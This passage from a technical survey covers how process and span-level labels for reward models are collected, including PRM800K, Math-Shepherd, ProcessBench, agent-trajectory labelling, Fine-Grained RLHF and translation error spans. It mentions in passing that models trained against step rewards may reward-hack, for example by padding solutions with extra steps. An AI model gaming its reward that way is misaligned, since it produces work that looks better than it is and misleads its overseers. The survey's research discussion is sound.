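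The dataset's builder then has to define what counts as an error. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The second condition covers steps that are true but lead to a dead end. Zheng and colleagues also count missing conditions and missing justifications, which captures some omissions that labels on existing text otherwise miss. PRM800K labels a step positive if it is correct and moves the solution forward, neutral if it is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and negative otherwise.

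Annotators usually read from the top and stop at the first error. If the first error is in step $k$, they label steps 1 to $k-1$ as 1 and step $k$ as 0. Uesato and colleagues also gave 0 to every later step, because their label meant "everything so far is correct". Lightman and colleagues left the later steps unlabelled.

A PRM trained on these labels returns a probability $p_i$ that step $i$ of a new solution is correct. Choosing between whole solutions requires one score for each, usually the product or the minimum of the step scores:

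$$S_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad S_{\text{min}} = \min_i \, p_i$$

The product and the minimum can favor different solutions. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.97, and another has five steps that each score 0.95. The products are 0.74 and 0.77, so the product favors the short solution, while the minimum favors the long one. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues. When neutral steps counted as good, their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When neutral steps counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

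### Why annotators stop at the first error

Labelling a solution only up to its first error takes little more time than judging the whole solution. Without an answer key, an annotator has to check the steps until they find a mistake or reach the end. By the time they can give a verdict, they already know where the first error is, if there is one, and recording it takes one more click. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each has a 10% chance of containing the first error if everything before it is right. The annotator then reads 6.5 steps on average for either task, and would need longer to label all ten.

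That extra click also adds information, because a verdict has only two possible values, while the position of the first error in a ten-step solution has eleven, counting "no error".

The argument fails if a program can check the final answer, because whole-solution labels then cost almost nothing, while the team must still pay for every step label. Lightman and colleagues concede that most of their own problems can be checked this way, but they expect checkable answers to be rarer in more complex domains.

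It is also less clear what a label means after an error. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds $x = 2$ when the right value is 3. The algebra that follows may be flawless, but every line uses the wrong value. Two careful annotators could reasonably disagree about whether those lines are correct, and their disagreement would count as label noise.

### Step labels against final answers

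Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared *process supervision*, which gives feedback on the reasoning, with *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback only on the final answer. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers then removed about 20% of the data, mainly from four annotators who often disagreed with the others. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

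The two kinds of supervision led to similar rates of wrong answers but different rates of faulty reasoning. A model that learned to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and a model rewarded only for right answers got 23.5% wrong. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained faulty steps. One of these faulty solutions works out how many masks a man needs for two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and still gives the correct answer of 12.

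These reasoning-error rates depend heavily on how the verdicts of the two raters who checked each solution are combined. The percentages above average them. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the rates are 4.8% for the imitating model and 7.9% for the other. If one rater is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. The imitating model does better either way, but about three quarters of the solutions marked as faulty were marked by only one rater.

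That comparison is between human-written solutions and final answers, so it doesn't test step labels. Uesato and colleagues did test them, by training reward models to choose among 96 sampled solutions. With a PRM, 14.1% of final answers were wrong and 3.5% of the right ones had faulty reasoning. With an ORM, the figures were 14.8% and 4.4%. The ORM had learned something close to step labels without being trained on them. Its predictions at each step matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, perhaps because a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer.

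Lightman and colleagues found a much larger difference. They used competition problems from the MATH dataset and a solution generator based on GPT-4. Before starting, labelers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test solutions, and the researchers kept checking them with hidden test items during the work. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since a reference solution might have biased them towards one method. After filtering, the resulting dataset, PRM800K, had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

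The team then tested its reward models on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the generator couldn't have seen in training. Given 100 samples per question, the PRM picked a correct answer for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The PRM's lead over the ORM ranged from 4 percentage points on the AMC mathematics competitions to 18 on AP Calculus, though the calculus exam had only 45 questions.

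The ORM and PRM in that test had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled version with smaller models. They used the large PRM instead of human labelers to give the same solutions either step labels or a single verdict. Models trained on step labels performed better than those trained on single verdicts at every dataset size.

The researchers used the same simulation to estimate the gain from *active learning*, or choosing the most informative items to label. They mostly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from a preliminary PRM, since that PRM must have misjudged at least one step. This made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The estimate depends on model-written labels, and human labelers may find such convincing mistakes harder to spot. Selection also skews the dataset, and only 13% of the solutions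 in the main phase of PRM800K ended in a right answer.

All these tests measure how well a reward model selects among finished samples. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the generator. A PRM that selects well may still be open to reward hacking when a model trains against it. Uesato and colleagues trained generators against both kinds of reward model, and the final-answer error was 12.7% with the ORM and 12.9% with the PRM.

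### How the two results fit together

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to differences in the amount of data. Uesato's PRM was trained on 1,560 labelled solutions, while the ORM was trained on 96 samples for each training problem. In the controlled experiment, a little process supervision also performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision did better when both had the same number of solutions.

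The difficulty of the problems probably matters just as much. Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had experts with doctoral-level training mark the first error in solutions to problems from four sources. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and, for olympiad-level problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking the final answer is therefore a good substitute for step labels on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH about half of the solutions that pass contain a mistake. The solutions came from twelve open models available in 2024, so current models may do better.

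On hard problems, step labels are more useful but also more difficult to collect. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, now a common test of PRMs, their experts hesitated so much over the olympiad problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined until three of them agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, and the final benchmark has 3,400. Even among the faulty solutions that remained, the first three experts had agreed on only 66.7% for GSM8K and 47.8% for Omni-MATH.

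Errors are also harder to find when the final answer is right. Uesato's annotators reached a kappa of 0.915 on the position of the first error in the training data, though this is somewhat too high because the researchers had removed annotators who disagreed on those same items. On a different set of solutions, all with right answers, annotators only had to judge whether the reasoning was sound, and kappa was 0.34. An annotator who sees a wrong answer knows there is an error to find. A team that wants a PRM to detect right answers reached by unsound reasoning therefore needs labels on the solutions that people label least reliably.

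### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to compute them from final answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after step $i$ and had a model finish it $N$ times. They then compared the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The step gets either a soft label, which is the share of continuations that succeed, or a hard label, which is 1 if any of them does:

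$$\ell_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad \ell_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Sampling eight continuations per step made it possible to label about 440,000 solutions without annotators. The drawback is computing time, since a ten-step solution needs up to 80 continuations.

Reinforcement learning against a PRM trained on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% using an ORM. On 160 GSM8K steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. The labels became less accurate when the researchers sampled more continuations, which they attributed to false positives.

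A hard label is 1 if at least one of the continuations sampled from a step succeeds, and 0 otherwise. It reflects the chance of success from that step onwards, which is different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a step contains an error, but the model notices and repairs it in 10% of continuations. The chance that this wrong step is labelled 1 is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model solves it from there only 10% of the time. With eight continuations, this step is labelled 0 in 43% of cases. Both steps have the same chance of success, so sampling more continuations cannot distinguish them.

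*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), also from Qwen, measured the damage. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from four sources and tested each resulting PRM in two ways. In the "best-of-8" test, the PRM chooses one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct. On ProcessBench, it has to find the first error or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy on faulty solutions and $b$ is the accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything.

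| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels are best at locating errors, although they are the smallest dataset. Qwen's continuation labels do slightly better in the best-of-8 test. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The best-of-8 test rewards a PRM for choosing such solutions and penalizes it for giving them low scores. On ProcessBench solutions of this type, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%. But the best-of-8 differences are small,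 and none of the four PRMs did better than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. ProcessBench also suits PRM800K, because both are based on finding the first error.

Step scores from continuations also need a different rule for combining them. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and a correct solution scores 0.5 on each of its first four steps and 1 on the fifth. The product of these scores is about 0.06, although the solution has no errors, because the product counts the same uncertainty four times. The last score correctly indicates that the solution is right. In the Qwen tests, the last score worked best for continuation-trained PRMs, and the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgments.

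Continuations remain useful for checking a model judge's labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the solutions, and training on them worked about as well on ProcessBench as training on all of the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released, which was built with this filter, scored 73.5, well above the one trained on human labels.

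Later work still shows large differences between kinds of labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are easier to obtain than the real step labels they replace. The paper's method beat a supervised PRM trained in the same setup, but Qwen's released PRM, which was trained on far more step-level data, had the best overall result.

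### Votes among model judges

A model judge can label steps directly, as in the third row of the table, without knowing the final answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) improved such labels by having Qwen3-32B, an open model, check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step. For training, they kept one written check per solution that agreed with the majority on every step.

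To test the labels, the researchers annotated 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves without seeing the judge's verdicts. The vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single pass matched on 76%. Most steps in a typical solution are correct, which can inflate raw agreement, so the 13-point gain on the same steps is more informative than the 89%.

The gain is also smaller than it would be if the 16 checks made independent mistakes, in which case a judge that is right 76% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote. This is because the same model tends to overlook the same errors each time, and more votes can't correct that.

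PRMs trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 63.9 with labels from a single pass. Labels from a judge that had the right final answer gave 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer misleads the judge, which then approves faulty steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. Even so, the answer helped compared with a single unaided pass. (They also used their PRMs as rewards in reinforcement learning, where some ways of rewarding steps led the model to pad its solutions with extra ones.)

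Voting improves a given judge's labels, but switching to a stronger judge can improve them more. In the Qwen tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when only prompted to find the error, higher than every trained PRM. Models have improved a great deal since. A team that needs step labels for mathematics today should probably get them from a strong reasoning model and pay experts to check a sample, especially solutions with right final answers.

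### Steps in agent and retrieval tasks

Suppose an agent has to find out why Paris kept the Eiffel Tower. Its first search returns hotel listings, and a second search with the same words in a different order returns the same listings. A third search finds that the tower was used as a radio antenna, and the agent answers correctly. No step contains an error, so labelling only the first error would mark the run as perfect, even though the second search was wasted. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for annotating agent runs, describes a real case with a correct answer and eight wasted search cycles.

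A search can be reasonable even if it fails, since its results can't be known beforehand. The labelling rules in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore count the first attempt in a series of searches as legitimate exploration, even if it is unsuccessful. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model proposed possible errors, and experts decided which were harmful and which were normal exploration. This saves time, though experts may look less closely at passages that the model didn't flag.

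One remedy is to label correctness and progress separately. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) includes a rubric for mathematical reasoning that first rates a step as valid, slightly flawed or invalid, then rates its progress as substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful. The agent's second search would be valid with minimal progress. PRM800K's neutral label served a similar purpose. However, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 models on human-labelled steps from tool-using agents and found that they leaned towards positive labels and struggled to recognize neutral steps.

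Continuations are better suited to measuring progress than correctness. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time from one point, and still 40% of the time after another search, the search made no progress. The useful label is the change in success rate from one step to the next. Estimating it requires running the agent many times from each point, which is slow and can be impossible when the agent's actions have lasting effects.

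Agents can also recover from mistakes, which undermines the practice of stopping the labels at the first one. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, studied models that answer questions by searching documents. They kept labelling after an error because a better search query can recover the run. Another language model judged whether each step was logically sound and supported by the retrieved documents. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run. They called an error persistent only if they could point to a later step that still relied on it.

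Other researchers start from the failure and work backwards. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators begin with a coding agent's failing test, find the step that produced the failure, and ask which earlier decision led to that step. They repeat this until they reach the earliest decision responsible. *CUADebug* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer, and its annotators also write down what the agent should have done. The step they identify can differ from the first error. If an agent edits the wrong file at step 3, undoes the edit at step 5 and misreads a log at step 9, the first error is at step 3, but step 9 caused the failure. Backward tracing avoids blaming repaired mistakes, but it can't be used on successful runs, including those with wasted steps.

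Agreement among annotators varies widely with the task. *TRAJDEBUG* required annotators to cite evidence for every error, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.538. For *ClawTrack* (2026), three people scored 50 agent turns on four qualities and reached a kappa of 0.874, and a model judge reached 0.851 against their average. The ClawTrack annotators had a rubric written for each task and scored turns that the researchers had picked out, while the TRAJDEBUG annotators had to search for errors in runs that averaged 27 steps. These results suggest that writing a rubric for each task, though extra work, may make labels more reliable than general instructions do. Even with rubrics, the ClawTrack judge matched people less well on whether the agent had checked its results sufficiently.

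There is some evidence that these labels improve agents. In *AgentProcessBench*, adding step scores to outcome scores led to better choices among several runs. Kim and colleagues trained the agent itself. For each question, they built a tree of possible next steps, paired better steps with worse ones from the same point, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Across five question-answering benchmarks, an average of 34.5% of answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 32.7% when they built the pairs from final-answer scores alone. The gain from the step judge ranged from 2.7 points on one benchmark to 0.2 on MuSiQue, where the agent answered only about one question in eight correctly.

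## Marking sentences and spans

Most prose doesn't divide into steps, but annotators can still mark the faulty text. In an answer about history, that might be as small as a date or as large as a digression. Wu and colleagues built a training method, Fine-Grained RLHF, on this kind of marking. They used human span labels to train a model and compared it with one trained on ordinary preferences from the same workers.

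### From marked spans to segment labels

The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that need answers several sentences long. Wu and colleagues paired each question with Wikipedia passages that contained the relevant facts. They trained T5-large, a small language model, to imitate 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer about 3,350 more questions. They chose 15 workers after reviewing some 70 attempts at a qualification task.

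Workers marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also noted whether the answer left out information. Each span got only one label, and irrelevance took priority, so workers didn't check the facts in irrelevant text. They then rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked. Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text accounted for 76% of the marked spans, and three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

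Because two workers seldom chose the same boundaries, the researchers snapped every span to fixed segments. For error type $k$, segment $j$ gets the label

$$g_j^k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a span of type } k \text{ overlaps segment } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The segments were clauses (sentences split at commas and semicolons) for irrelevance and related errors, sentences for factual errors, and the whole answer for missing information. In the Eiffel answer, marking either "1899" or "opened in 1899" produces the same label for sentence 2. The label is less precise than the mark. If the sentence had read "Eiffel's company built the tower, which opened in 1899", the label would also cover the correct half.

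Two workers labelled each of 300 answers and agreed on 83% of clauses, 92% of sentences and 85% of judgments about completeness. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, which depends on how common errors are at each unit. In the training data, about 48% of clauses, 32% of sentences and 75% of answers had the relevant fault. If the 300 answers had similar rates, kappa would be roughly 0.66 for clauses, 0.82 for sentences and 0.60 for completeness. The sentence estimate is probably too high, because the 32% leaves out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. Workers still agreed fairly well on which sentence contained an error, even when they disagreed on where it began.

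### Three reward models, one training signal

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. Two of these models are classifiers that read the whole answer and predict whether each clause or sentence contains an error, returning −1 if it does and +1 if it doesn't. When training the factuality classifier, the researchers skipped sentences that workers had marked only as irrelevant, because nobody had checked their facts and treating them as correct would have added label noise.

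The completeness model returns a single score and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. To get training pairs from the workers' rewrites, the researchers identified the passage sentences that each rewrite drew on, sampled four new answers to the same question, and ranked them by how well they covered those sentences. This gave 6,821 pairs without workers having to compare them.

During reinforcement learning, token $t$ receives the reward

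$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\, d_t$$

Here $K$ is the number of reward models, $L_k$ is the number of segments that model $k$ scores, $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$, $R_k$ is the score and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The final term is the usual drift penalty, where $d_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ under the policy minus its log-probability under the frozen copy. The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

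Suppose the classifiers judge the Eiffel answer correctly and the completeness model gives it −1. Sentence 1 gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Sentence 2 is relevant but false, so it gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Sentence 3 gets 0.3 at its comma and 0.8 at its end. Sentence 4 gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 because the answer is missing a reason. The penalty for the wrong date now comes at the end of its own sentence, which leaves PPO's value network far less credit assignment to learn.

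Separate reward models also let a developer change the weight of each reward after the annotation is finished. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became almost 50% longer, and the share of sentences that the factuality model classified as factual rose from 76% to 86%. But the rewards conflict, and training without the relevance model made the answers much longer still.

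### What the accuracy figures compare

Each of the four reward models had a different task, so the much higher accuracies of the fine-grained models are not directly comparable with that of the model trained on overall preferences. The last column below gives the approximate score from always guessing the more common label, based on the label shares in the training data.

| Prediction | Training labels | Accuracy | Constant guess |
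|---|---|---|---|
| Is this clause irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 15,438 clauses | 69.6% | 52% |
| Does this sentence contain a factual error? | 5,011 sentences | 77.8% | 68% |
| Which answer is more complete? | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% | 50% |
| Which answer is better overall? | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% | 50% |

The factuality model has the highest accuracy but beats a constant guess by only about 10 points, compared with 18 for the relevance model and 21 for the completeness model. Even these margins aren't directly comparable, because the completeness pairs come from a mechanical rule, whose consistency may make it easier to learn than human judgment.

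The highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to reach is lower on the overall preferences, because all four answers to a question came from the same model and are hard to tell apart. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on only about 65% of pairs that came from the same model. If the labels match a careful judgment two times in three, a reward model that always made the careful judgment would agree with about 67% of the labels.

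Wu and colleagues take the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault. They may well be right, but a direct test would have workers answer both questions about the same pairs and compare their agreement. The narrower labels were also sometimes ambiguous. When the researchers read 20 clauses on which the relevance model's predictions differed from the workers' labels, all 20 involved background information, where the line between helpful and irrelevant is unclear.

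### The claim of equal cost

According to Wu and colleagues, fine-grained feedback costs no more than preferences. Both tasks took a worker about six minutes per question and paid about $1.65. But a worker giving fine-grained feedback spent that time on one answer, marking its errors, locating the missing facts in the passages and rewriting it. A worker giving preferences read four answers and judged all six pairs in the same time, which comes to about a minute and a half per answer.

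Neither figure gives the time for span marking alone. The rewrite probably took a good part of the six minutes, and only the completeness model, one of the three reward models, used it. Workers also had to read the passages in both tasks, which narrows any difference between them. A team could collect just one comparison per question, or just the marked spans, in less than six minutes. The study supports the narrower claim that the same money per question buys either one fully annotated and corrected answer or six overlapping comparisons.

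### Results after training

Workers compared answers from the two trained models on 200 test questions. They preferred Fine-Grained RLHF's answer on 30.5% of questions and the preference-trained model's on 24.5%, and called the other 45% ties. Excluding ties, Fine-Grained RLHF had 61 wins and 49 losses. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 29% of such samples, so the result doesn't show a clear overall improvement.

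The evidence on specific faults is stronger. Workers found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text in the answers from Fine-Grained RLHF. They judged its answers more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. The method also at least matched the preference-trained model on overall preference, even though only the preference-trained model was trained on it directly. But that model is a weak baseline, because it learned from a reward model with 57.2% accuracy.

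The comparison also changes several things at once, any of which could explain the gains. Fine-Grained RLHF uses smaller units, separate scores for each type of fault, mostly absolute labels, and information from the rewrites.

A second experiment isolates where the reward goes. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text, with scores from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. One version received a single reward at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused. Write $\tau_j$ for the toxicity of the text up to sentence $j$, with $n$ sentences in total. The sentence rewards add up to

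$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\tau_{j-1} - \tau_j) = \tau_0 - \tau_n$$

Since $\tau_0$ is a constant, both versions reward the same thing in total and differ only in when they give the reward. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each set. This average fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text.

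This is good evidence for dense rewards, with some limits. Continuations were at most 48 tokens long, the same detector supplied both the rewards and the test scores, and the researchers tuned the two versions separately, so their drift penalties differed. No annotator marked a span, so the experiment doesn't show whether human span labels are accurate enough to give the same benefit.

### Error spans in machine translation

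Researchers in machine translation have been marking error spans for much longer, mainly to evaluate systems, and have measured the time and agreement more carefully. Their most detailed protocol, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), dates from 2014. Annotators mark each error, choose a category such as "mistranslation" or "punctuation", and rate it as major or minor. The usual score for a segment, which here means a sentence or paragraph, is

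$$S_{\text{MQM}} = -5\,n_{\text{major}} - n_{\text{minor}}$$

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler protocol, ESA. Annotators mark error spans as major or minor without choosing a category, then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100. In a test on English-to-German translations, the median time per segment was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 seconds for MQM. ESA annotators also don't need MQM training, and trained experts cost about twice as much per hour.

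To check whether annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the random words only 56% of the time, but their final rating was lower for the damaged version than for the original 86% of the time. Annotators evidently notice some errors that they don't mark. The ratings also agreed with an independent set of high-quality MQM labels better than span counts did. A team that collects spans should therefore also ask for an overall rating, which takes little extra time once the annotator has read the text.

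Agreement on the spans themselves is low. When MQM annotators repeated their work two months later, they marked an overlapping error only 29% of the time, and one with the same severity and category 12% of the time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured agreement between annotators with an F1 score that counts two spans as a match if they share at least one character. Even by this lenient standard, F1 was 0.51 on a public MQM dataset and 0.45 on a public ESA dataset. For minor errors, it was 0.33 and 0.23.

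Labels can depend more on the annotators than on the protocol. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) repeated an ESA campaign from WMT, the annual machine translation conference, on English-to-Russian translations. Their in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the original annotators. Expert translators marked seven times as many, but they used the researchers' own protocol, RATE, which has ten main error types and five severity levels.

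| Study | Protocol and annotators | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocmi and colleagues | MQM, trained professionals | 49 s | 0.5 |
| Kocmi and colleagues | ESA, bilingual speakers or translators | 34 s | 0.5 and 1.0 in two runs |
| Popov and colleagues | ESA, original WMT annotators | 34 s | 0.7 |
| Popov and colleagues | ESA, in-house evaluators | 148 s | 3.3 |
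| Popov and colleagues | RATE, expert translators | 379 s | 4.7 |

The in-house evaluators' extra marks probably reflect real differences, not just stricter annotation. Their ratings separated the eight translation systems into six statistically distinct groups, while the original ratings separated them into two.

Missed errors matter for training because every unmarked segment becomes an example of correct text. If hurried annotators find one error in five, the other four enter the dataset as "no error". Even when annotators agree closely, unmarked text may be unreliable although the marked spans are reliable. Researchers can directly measure how many errors annotators miss by planting errors in the text, as in the ESA study.

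Showing annotators several outputs at once can save time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations either one at a time or side by side. With three translations on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' ratings fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. The annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so the time per marked error fell by only 13%. The result still suggests that Wu's workers could have annotated several answers to one question in less than six minutes per answer, because they would have read the passages only once.

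### Models as span annotators

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared models with crowdworkers on finding errors in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

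Low agreement with people doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because people's marks are often wrong or doubtful too. The researchers judged a sample of 216 model annotations without knowing which model had produced them and found 49.5% fully correct. They then checked 108 annotations by the crowdworkers, all of whom had passed a qualification test, and found 45% correct. The samples weren't matched, since the first also covered a harder task, but about half of the marks in each were wrong or doubtful.

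Almaghout and colleagues tested four models on marking errors in translations and found that they agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other. The models' F1 with human annotators was 0.39 to 0.44 on the MQM data, where people reached 0.51 with each other, and about 0.30 on the ESA data, where people reached 0.45. Two of the models had reasoning switched off and a third had it set to low, so stronger reasoning models may do better. When the instructions called for Egyptian Arabic and a score of zero for the wrong variety, human annotators consistently gave zero to accurate translations into standard Arabic, but all four models accepted them.

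The same study found that when a model gave the start and end positions of an error, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words it had quoted. The researchers fixed this by searching the text for the quoted words. Anyone using a model for span annotation should ask for a quotation and compute the position from it.

Narrow definitions seem to help both people and models. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), native speakers and a model labelled phrases in which a chatbot corrected or endorsed a user's false statement. In English, line-level kappa was 0.82 between two people and 0.78 between the model and people. Agreement between people was as high or higher in three other languages, but there the annotators started from a shared set of draft labels. One label per response would have hidden the fact that 29% of responses to requests for information contained both a correction and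 an endorsement.

Models can also draft marks for people to revise. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), such drafts reduced the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds. The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, because annotators ended up with three times as many marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) also found modest savings. Revising existing marks took 12% less time than the first annotation for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

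When the model found no error, annotators rarely added one. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* treats this as a sign that the model misses few errors, but annotators may also have trusted the model's blank annotation and read less carefully. Planting errors in segments the model left unmarked would distinguish the two explanations.

A smaller specialized model is another option. *SOPO* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to find unsupported spans. The model achieved leading results on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to retrieved documents.

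### Rewards for factual sentences

Since 2025, researchers have also computed sentence-level factuality rewards automatically during training. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, split a model's reasoning into sentences and used a small verifier to compare each one with Wikipedia evidence. The verifier decides whether the evidence supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. If GRPO gives the response a credit of $A$, each token in the sentence receives

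$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if the evidence supports the sentence} \\ -|A| & \text{if the evidence contradicts it} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the Eiffel answer has a credit of −0.75, sentence 3 receives +0.75, and only sentence 2, which is false, keeps the −0.75. If the answer had received positive credit, sentence 2 would still be penalized. The sentence shares in *S2T-RLHF* never change sign, so they can't give a sentence credit of the opposite sign to the answer's. One drawback is that a supported but useless sentence in a wrong answer also receives positive credit.

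Li and Ng compared their method with two versions of GRPO, one that used only final answers and one that added the average sentence score to the response's reward. Their method did better than either version on a mathematics test and on a test of recognizing false answers. The second comparison is more informative because both methods used the same sentence scores.

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, replaced the verifier with a signal that takes much less computation. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and the method uses an index to count how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. The reward is −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, zero for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. The method also rewards a correct final answer. Training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes across two models, compared with about 10 hours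 for Li and Ng's method.

The signal is noisy. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with a count of at least 20 were correct, as were 24% of those with a count of zero. The signal also depends on phrasing. The method ignores pairs that contain a pronoun, so "It opened in 1899" would probably score zero.

Fan and colleagues also measured how much the placement of this signal matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three ways and tested it on five sets of factual questions. Average accuracy was 32.6% without the sentence signal, 35.5% when they averaged the signal over the response, and 37.7% when each sentence kept its own reward. Averaging gave lower accuracy than per-sentence rewards on all five sets. A little over half of the total gain came from adding the signal, and the rest from assigning it to the right sentence.

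These experiments and the toxicity test are the best evidence for sentence-level rewards, because each keeps the same source of signal and changes how training assigns it. All of them used automatic scores. They show that noisy sentence labels can be useful, but not that people should be paid to write them, since a verifier with access to evidence can produce them for every new answer during training.

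### Faults that have no span

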